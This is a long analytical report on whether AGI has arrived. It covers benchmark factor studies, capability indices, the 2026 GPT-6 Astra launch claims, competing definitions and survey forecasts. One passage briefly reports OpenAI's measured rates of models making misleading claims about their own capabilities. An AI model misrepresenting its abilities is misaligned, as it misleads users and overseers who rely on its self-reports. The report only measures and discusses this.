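Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined a wider mix of benchmarks in 2025 and found that the largest component explained only about half of the variation in scores. Models scored high on the next component if they were good at working as agents but bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude. This second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it matched what people believed about Anthropic's priorities at the time.

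Krakauer removed the general factor from five tests and found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. Krakauer interprets this as a sign of specialized abilities that the general factor had masked. But most of the effect follows from how the factor is removed. The factor gave all five tests nearly equal weight, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a strength on one test has to come with weaknesses on others. For five tests, that alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, even if the remaining scores were pure noise. The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of specialization. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

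Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening, since it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward. The second figure comes from only four models and four tests, and newer models score so close to the maximum on some of these tests that small differences have a large effect on the result.

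Zhu used 11 of the leaderboard's tests to predict models' scores on each of the other four, which test paid work or the use of software tools. A simple average of the 11 scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. This small improvement appeared consistently with the statistical methods that fitted best, but disappeared with others. A single number therefore predicts most of the difference between models on these four tests, though probably not all of it.

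### A common factor in a jagged profile

A model can be better at some tasks than others even if there is a strong common factor. Suppose four successive versions of Clerk and an experienced office worker take the same four tests.

| | Tax returns | Translation | Coding | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk 1 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Clerk 2 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 5 |
| Clerk 3 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 20 |
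| Clerk 4 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 25 |
| Office worker | 80 | 80 | 60 | 95 |

Across the four versions of Clerk, scores on every pair of tests are positively correlated. The average correlation is 0.78, and the largest component accounts for 84 percent of the variation. Yet Clerk 4 beats the office worker on three tests and trails by 70 points on the fourth, floor plans. Correlations measure whether the versions that do better on one test also do better on another, regardless of how high the scores are overall. If every version gained 60 points on floor plans, most of the gap would close and no correlation would change.

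The table also shows how general progress can make two skills look linked when they aren't, which is a problem with the studies. Scores on all four tests tend to rise with each new version, and those for tax returns and translation have a correlation of 0.71. But if we draw a straight trend line for each test, any version above the line for one is below it for the other. Clerk 2, for example, is 3 points below the trend on tax returns and 9 points above it on translation. Once we subtract the trends, the correlation is −1, though four models are far too few to establish anything.

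### Is there a common ability behind the correlations?

Several factors besides general progress over time may make the abilities of AI models rise together. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text and work on the same well-known benchmarks, and spending more on computing tends to improve many skills at once. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task.

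Epoch AI's earlier article describes two kinds of world that could produce the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but the scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on them all. Progress could be just as broad in a contingent world, but companies would have to pay for each improvement. Even in a deep world, the underlying ability could come in degrees, so a strong common factor in the scores wouldn't show that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks.

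Much of the common variation remained when several researchers tried to remove the shared influences statistically. When Kearns controlled for model size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That is still about as high as the average correlation between human tests, although all of Kearns's tasks were multiple-choice. Removing the time trend reduced the largest component's share from 90 to 77 percent in Krakauer's data. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the shared variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent in Zhu's data, though the sample was too small to rule out no change.

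These adjustments can remove too little, since two models of the same size and age may still differ in the quality of their training data. They can also remove too much. If more computing produces a real general ability, controlling for computing removes part of that ability. Children's vocabulary and arithmetic both improve with age, but the improvement is still real. Kearns argues that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale, yet model size explained only 47 percent of the variation in it, and Kearns acknowledges that the data can't establish causation.

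Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) comes fairly close to doing this. It extracted the main component of scores on 12 tests of physical and spatial understanding and found that it had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on general tests, such as reading documents. A common ability could explain this, but models that read documents well may also have had more practice with pictures of rooms and objects. As with the ARC games, outsiders can't tell how much relevant practice a model has had.

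An experiment would separate the two explanations better. A developer could make ten identical copies of a model, give each the same amount of extra training in a different field, such as chemistry, law or music, and then give every copy new tests in all ten fields. If a common ability drives the scores, the chemistry copy should also improve at law and music. If the correlations come from developers working on everything at once, it should improve mostly at chemistry. The result could also be mixed, with training in coding improving scores in mathematics but not in reading floor plans.

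### A single index of capability

Epoch AI already puts models on one line. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI estimates one capability number for each model and two numbers for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch AI sets the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and that of GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72 percent on ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, and 59 percent on WeirdML, where α is 0.08.

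The index predicts most scores well, but it assumes that one number is enough, so a good fit doesn't prove that one ability exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, accepts that a single number can't fully describe a model. The distances on the scale are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post from 2026, compares the index to IQ, where modeling assumptions determine the intervals. A rise from 140 to 150 needn't reflect the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140.

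A more serious problem appears when people are placed on the same scale as the models. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and hardly better than chance on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, while many models show the opposite pattern. A scale that gives each test a single difficulty can't fit both results, because the puzzles would have to be easier than the science test for people and harder for those models.

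The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore uses four scales. At the end of August, it estimated that the best models had passed even committees of experts on scientific knowledge and had roughly reached the level of skilled generalists on long tasks for agents. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not experts. The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests, which nobody had run on the newest models. These estimates are uncertain because the researchers had only 6 percent of the possible scores and had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

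### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale can rank all minds. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to divide them into types or weight them, so formulas that are about equally plausible will give the same machine very different scores. They argue that using human abilities as the standard doesn't help, because it favors whatever humans happen to be good at.

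Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the picture too small for a person to notice. Critics often treat such errors as proof that a system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in a person.

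They write that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. The best reply is that the measured correlations among current AI models are strong, which makes the choice of weights matter much less. Clerk 4 has the highest score of the four versions on every test, so it comes first under any weighting. A tester who weighted the other three tests equally would have to give floor plans more than three-quarters of the total weight to rank Clerk 1 above Clerk 2.

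This reply shows that a single index is a reasonable way to track progress from one model to the next, but most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people. With equal weights, the office worker beats Clerk 4 by 78.75 to 76.25. If floor plans count for 20 percent instead of 25, and the other tests share the rest equally, Clerk 4 wins by 79.7 to 77.7. The strong correlations among versions of Clerk don't prevent this reversal, because the worker has a different pattern of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right about the comparison that matters most for AGI.

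The choice of weights would stop mattering if a machine beat people on every test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. Even so, any particular advantage could disappear. When they wrote their paper in February 2026, people were far better than AI at learning unfamiliar games, but GPT-6 Astra had largely erased that advantage by September.

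## Has AGI already been built?

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also quotes him as saying it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

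Brockman also hedged, saying that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked if OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman said that one of three models would cross most people's threshold: the previous model, Astra or the next one.

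On September 6, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data center there. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and invested $30 billion in it in February, so Huang had a financial interest in the claim, though that doesn't make him wrong.

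Huang had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" in March, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. But he was answering Fridman's question about a billion-dollar company, and he added that the company might not last. In September he gave neither a definition nor a qualification.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither September statement named a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web suggests that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but that phrase doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. But he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

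### The case that AGI already exists

Seven months before Astra, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but that we can still recognize clear cases. For example, people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

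Their standard is breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- expert level: olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
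- superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries

Chen and his colleagues think the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two. They don't require the third, because hardly any people reach it. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the four researchers want to judge machines the same way.

They also answer the common objection that language models don't form their own goals or start work unprompted. They accept that this is true but argue that intelligence doesn't require it, since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, objected that general intelligence might require forming new goals when circumstances change. Astra has since played unfamiliar games well without being told how to win, which weakens Conner's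 objection. An oracle would still not meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

The *Nature* commentary replies to the objection about errors that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. Another commenter objected that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their own answers are shaky, while a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. This objection is stronger than pointing to the errors alone, because users can check an answer they know is doubtful. OpenAI reports progress on a related problem, models making misleading claims about their own capabilities. On an internal test, Astra's rate of such claims was 4.2 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

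Critics also say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and his colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. A language model that can predict what happens to a full glass when somebody pulls the tablecloth away would meet this standard. That is enough for a definition of AGI based on performance, but it won't satisfy anyone who shares Searle's concern, because the man in his Chinese room could give the same answer without understanding it.

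On slow learning, the four researchers similarly argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning. The *Nature* argument therefore assumes that intelligence is a level of performance, and people who share Chollet's definition have no reason to accept the conclusion.

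### Does it matter how the machine works?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, rejects the performance standard. He imagines a table listing a good reply to every possible typed message. A machine that looked up its answers there would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that we should consider how a machine produces its answers as well as how good they are.

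Maudlin accepts that no real table could be that large, since his point is about the definition. The example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that language models lack it, because they solve problems whose answers nobody stored in advance.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models aren't comparable. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks token prediction is enough to explain the models' behavior. He would accept a system as AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain what it did.

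No computer program could meet this standard, because every program does what its mechanism makes it do. Vannacci nevertheless says AGI is possible in principle. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also does little to explain why it can solve one problem and not another. In Johnson's article, Bergen similarly says that researchers don't understand why their methods succeeded.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a simpler objection. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. On that view, AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another. This fits the evidence better than a plain yes or no, but anyone who uses the term still has to choose a sense.

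### The case that it doesn't

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, came to the opposite conclusion in *Do we already have AGI?* in April 2026. He checked the models of the time against four definitions: the Competent level in *Levels of AGI*, the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, the definition in OpenAI's Charter, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's standard of matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He thought the models failed all four.

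Chen and his colleagues argue that a machine needn't be able to do everything, because no individual can. Todd's best reply is a list of things that models did worse than almost everyone. They struggled to manage projects longer than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, couldn't fly a drone, and dealt badly with people who tried to cheat them. They also couldn't learn from more than about a week of experience, and they misjudged how confident to be. These failures are harder to excuse than an ordinary person's gaps, which are mostly in specialist subjects they never studied.

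Astra has narrowed some of the gaps. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and Ethan Mollick found that it could work on a complex project for days. Todd also said that models were weaker than experts at original research, but Astra has since helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best result of 240. Astra is still weak at retaining what it learns, and it fails most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index.

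Some people told Todd that the models already had enough raw intelligence and only lacked the right software around them. He doubted this, since some of the gaps seemed to be in basic skills. He added that if the necessary software doesn't exist yet, neither does AGI. That is right if AGI is defined by what a working system can do, but less clear if it is defined as a kind of mind, which might be present before anybody has built the tools to use it.

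Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the models need more than better tools. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that they will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, though AGI could. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply accusing Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions".

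Two Australian researchers were also unconvinced. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said Astra had not achieved AGI, because the term has no stable definition to judge it by. But if the term is too vague to judge by, her argument counts equally against a firm denial.

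### Four older tests

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. In a 2025 trial at the University of California San Diego, judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of its games, according to Johnson's university article, so they were right in only 27 percent.

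For that result, the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, judges picked it as the human 36 percent of the time, which is below chance but above the rate Turing had predicted. The AGI Society lists evidence only from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. A five-minute chat also leaves little time to test whether the machine can learn or finish a long job.

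The coffee test requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American says people often attribute it to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Astra has no body, and OpenAI's launch results include no robot tests. The test is a poor measure of intelligence alone, since it also requires working hands. Chen and his colleagues point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent, though he would have failed the coffee test for most of his career.

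Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to enroll at a university, take the same classes as the other students and earn a degree. Astra could probably pass many of the exams, since it scored 96 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI hasn't reported an attempt at a whole degree. The test would be most informative about whether a machine can still use in its third year what it learned in its first, and an online degree could test that without a robot.

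The newest of the four comes from a bet that Marcus made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. They chose ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027:

1. follow a new film and answer questions about it
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies without invented facts
4. learn almost any new video game within hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
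6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
7. write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
9. make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The AGI Society would treat success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of general intelligence. Tasks 7 to 9 require world-class work, so a machine that did all the others would pass only seven. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that a machine is less capable than an ordinary person.

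In a post reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. AI now looks close to succeeding at tasks 4 and 10. Astra learned the ARC games very efficiently, though they are much simpler than most commercial video games. It also turned a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, into a form that a computer could check. Marcus and Brundage's task requires doing this for arbitrary proofs, so one success isn't enough, but AI does seem to have made some progress on the list.

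### One model under each definition

The table applies this report's main definitions to Astra. The date is that of the evidence, which sometimes concerns an earlier model.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, not narrow | Yes | Writes code, fills in forms and learns unfamiliar games | September 2026 |
| Chen and colleagues: as broad and deep as a person | Yes | They accepted earlier, weaker models | February 2026 |
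| "Levels of AGI", Emerging | Yes | ChatGPT already had this rating | 2023 |
| "Levels of AGI", Competent | Unsettled | Strong test results, but no agreed list of tasks | September 2026 |
| Legg: every ordinary cognitive task | Probably not | Didn't reuse its game shorthand in later tasks | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's Charter: most economically valuable work | No | Completed 20.83% of freelance projects; 41.4% on AutomationBench | September–October 2026 |
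| OpenAI: "generally smarter than humans" | Can't say | No stated tasks or comparison group | September 2026 |
| Drop-in remote worker | No | Failed nearly four in five freelance projects | October 2026 |
| *A Definition of AGI*: 100% on ten abilities | Not scored | GPT-5 scored 57% | October 2025 |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | No verdict | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no cut-off | 2007 |
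| Voss: can learn anything | Unsettled | Learns new games quickly; little evidence of lasting learning | September 2026 |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people | Not shown | Matches people on short games; ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI | September 2026 |
| Byrnes and Ruthenis: a special mechanism | No, in their view | Both doubt language models have it; nobody has run Byrnes's main test | September 2025–June 2026 |
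| Deutsch: can explain anything explainable | Not shown | He would accept a solution to quantum gravity with the reasons behind it | September 2025 |

Astra qualifies under three of these definitions, but so did earlier models. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that the AGI era began in September 2026. Astra made the biggest difference to the evidence on efficient learning.

If broad test performance makes Astra AGI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could also be called AGI. In OpenAI's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while Astra scored 61.2. Fable 5.1 also scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 65 percent to Astra's 57.2 percent.

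### Which system should we judge?

Astra's score on the ARC games rose sharply when the harness preserved its private reasoning. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a model stores memories in its weights or on a scratchpad, as long as the whole system can learn and adapt. He is right if AGI is defined by performance. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes through a long job and search earlier parts of it, so any evaluation of Codex should include those notes.

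Including the harness can also give a model credit for knowledge that people supplied, as happened with some of the harnesses for the ARC games. Brockman offers some evidence that this is becoming less of a problem. During the year, OpenAI staff had carefully written instructions to show their models how to do particular jobs, but many of them now make Astra's work worse.

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. As the AGI Society notes, Astra doesn't necessarily have the abilities shown by the company's other models.

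Suppose a laboratory has one model that can prove theorems and another that can book flights, but neither can do both. Their combined results would describe a system that the laboratory doesn't have. An unreleased model could still be AGI, in which case someone would have built AGI even if Astra didn't qualify. But outsiders hear mainly about such a model's successes, and they can learn very little from a famous proof about whether the same model can run an office for a month.

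The name "Astra" covers more than one setup. OpenAI's launch tables report Astra's best score across all levels of reasoning effort, and for some cybersecurity tests, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that customers get. The public version refuses to write code that exploits security flaws, which matters to customers who want such code but doesn't mean that Astra lacks the ability to write it.

### Who has moved the goalposts?

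Forrester, a consulting firm, declared AGI "barely competent" and accused critics of pushing the definition toward superintelligence. The accusation is fair against someone who sets a standard and abandons it when a machine meets it, but less fair when a new critic proposes a harder test, or when nobody had claimed that passing the old test was enough.

The Turing test is the clearest case of a standard that people dropped after machines met it. Turing thought passing it would be good enough evidence of thinking, and for decades many people treated it as the goal. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* now calls the test "defunct". But Searle rejected it in 1980, long before any machine could pass, so he didn't change his mind to avoid an unwelcome result.

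ARC Prize and *A Definition of AGI* both said before Astra's launch that high benchmark scores would not be enough to call a system AGI, so neither is changing its standard by withholding the label now.

Forrester's criticism of Marcus is only partly convincing. He says that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks. But Marcus and Brundage chose those tasks at the end of 2024, almost a year before the paper appeared, so Marcus didn't invent them to exclude Astra. Forrester's stronger point is that several of the tasks demand more than general intelligence, since very few people could win a Nobel Prize.

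Some definitions of AGI have become easier to meet. According to Scientific American, in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Many definitions no longer require a machine to grease a car or have a fight. OpenAI has also become less demanding. Its Charter set a standard based on most economically valuable work, but Brockman announced the AGI era without showing that Astra met it. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), Brockman says that AGI has come in bits and pieces instead of the single big moment he once expected.

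Critics can protect themselves from the charge by naming their tasks in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did. Walsh named none in his prediction about eight-year-olds, so if Astra's successor learned to do one task that a child can do, he could look for another.

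## When does a dispute about the definition hide a dispute about forecasts?

Two people can agree on all of Astra's test results and still disagree about whether it is AGI. They may only be using the term differently, or they may expect different things from AI over the next 20 years. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell which.

He starts with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk also moves, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes around the squirrel depends on what "goes around" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because its belly faces him the whole time. Once people separate the two meanings, they no longer disagree.

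Few disputes are this tidy, so Chalmers suggests a procedure:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a claim, in the words that remain, that the two sides still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it was probably only about the word.

If people stop using a disputed term and still disagree about something, that disagreement is part of the original dispute if settling it, either way, would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question too. Suppose two people argue about whether language models can become AGI. When they stop using the word "AGI", they find that they disagree about whether a language model could run a company for a year without help. If agreeing about the company would end their argument about AGI, they were arguing partly about what language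 models will be able to do, and not only about the definition.

### Two forecasters without the word

Suppose Nora says AGI will arrive in 2027 and Felix says 2045. Someone asks them both to avoid the term "AGI" and instead give the date by which each of five events is 50% likely to have happened.

| Event | Nora | Felix | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system matches the median adult on 95 percent of a fixed list of desk tasks | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
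| One system completes 80 percent of freelance computer projects acceptably | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| AI does all of AI research without human help | 2029 | 2039 | 10 |
| Robots can do most physical jobs as well and as cheaply as people | 2034 | 2041 | 7 |
| Machines actually do half of all paid work, weighted by 2026 wages | 2038 | 2045 | 7 |

Nora was using "AGI" for the first event and Felix for the last, which put their dates 18 years apart. If both use her meaning, the dates are 2027 and 2028, and the gap shrinks to one year. If both use his, the dates are 2038 and 2045, and the gap is seven years. The share of the original gap that comes from the definition therefore depends on which event they compare.

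They disagree most about AI research, which neither of them meant by "AGI". A government deciding how quickly to prepare should probably care more about that 10-year gap than about the original 18-year one.

As Chalmers points out, using the same word can also hide a disagreement. Suppose a third forecaster, Ines, also says "AGI in 2045", but by AGI she means AI that can do the desk tasks. She and Felix seem to agree, but he expects AI to be able to do those tasks 17 years earlier than she does.

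A forecast needs a probability as well as a date, even when the event is well defined. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from October 2023. The combined forecast gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Two readers could cite this same forecast, one to say that AGI might come by 2027 and the other to say that it will probably take until 2047.

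### Definitions with a forecast built in

People often choose a definition that suits what they expect to happen. Someone who expects a sudden change has a good reason to reserve the term "AGI" for what comes after it. Byrnes, who expects a new kind of algorithm to transform the world quickly, doesn't count today's language models as AGI.

Todd also associates the term "AGI" with upheaval. He thinks AI that can do almost everything people can might cause explosive economic growth, and he calls it "rhetorically deflationary" to say that AGI is already here. If people believed it, they would ask why the world hadn't become much stranger. But the lack of upheaval is evidence against AGI only for someone who expects AGI to cause upheaval. Someone who thinks human-level AI would spread slowly would expect its first few years to look fairly normal.

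Someone who expects steady progress can put the threshold for AGI almost anywhere. If the share of tasks a system passes rises by four percentage points a year, moving the pass mark from 80 to 90 percent delays AGI by two and a half years, although nothing special happens on either date.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption and deny that any threshold matters. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI Snake Oil (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and affected the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, so they think a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

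Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system's effects depend on what people let it do. However clever an AI is, it can't outperform medical researchers if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. OpenAI's phrase about outperforming people at most valuable work therefore describes the world as well as the system. They conclude that we could identify AGI only after seeing what it had changed.

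Their other argument is that useful technologies take decades to spread, because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganize, and governments have to write new rules. This is a forecast, and people who expect faster adoption can reject it without disputing any definition. Sarma and colleagues give evidence for both sides. Electricity took two to four decades to produce broad productivity gains in American manufacturing, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Very capable AI might also help companies adopt it, which electricity couldn't do.

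Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about what would happen if AI could improve itself without limit. Some of the effects might be sudden, and they want governments to have early warning of this ability. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture it. So they allow that there could be a milestone, but deny that "AGI" is a good name for it.

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues separates three stages that forecasters often confuse. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products, and later it has measurable effects on things like jobs and national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

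### A 69-year gap in one survey

In the 2023 survey, two questions that seem to be about the same thing produced very different forecasts. One group of respondents forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the survey called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Another group forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labor. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

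This is odd, because an occupation is either a large task or a collection of tasks. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, by a former employee of AI Impacts, the group that ran the surveys, lists the forecast dates, which were 75 years apart in the 2016 survey and 104 years apart in the 2022 survey.

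Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but both questions told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The RAND review, which itself discusses the confusion over definitions, also mixes up two of them. In one place it says this survey defined HLMI as doing most professions as well as a typical person. That much easier definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

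### What caused the gap?

The surveyors chose at random who got which question, so the gap is very unlikely to come from having more optimists in one group. Something about the questions must have caused it. But the two sets of questions differed in at least three ways:

- One asked about tasks and the other about occupations.
- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
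- Before the main question, one group considered a few specific tasks. The other considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that machines would be among the last to take over.

Differences in how respondents understood "task" and "occupation" could explain the result. In a preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. The former AI Impacts employee's best guess is that people pictured a "task" as something narrow and well specified. If so, the two groups were forecasting different events, even though the surveyors meant "task" to include whole occupations.

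The earlier questions could also explain it. Respondents expected machines to take longer to match surgeons and AI researchers than to do any of the 39 specific tasks in the survey. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may give a later date for "every occupation" than someone who has just thought about folding laundry, even if both understand the definitions.

A third possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction about adoption, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which machines have already taken the jobs. Also, only one group had to assume that no disaster would interrupt science, so the other group may have allowed for one. The former employee doubts that the disaster assumption mattered, because most people would have had to read the wording very closely.

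We can't separate these explanations using the survey, because all three differences appeared together. A better experiment would vary them independently, with eight versions of the survey to cover every combination. With 1,600 respondents, each version would get 200. If changing "task" to "occupation" shifted the dates regardless of the earlier questions, the wording would be responsible.

The survey did include one clean experiment of this kind. Using the same definition of HLMI, some respondents estimated the years in which its arrival would reach three given probabilities, while others estimated the probability that it would arrive by three given dates. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Neither the definition nor the topics of the earlier questions can explain that difference.

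This is good evidence that many respondents had no firm date in mind. It doesn't show that any particular person held contradictory beliefs, because each person saw only one format. To check for contradictions, researchers would have to ask the same people in both formats, or about both tasks and occupations.

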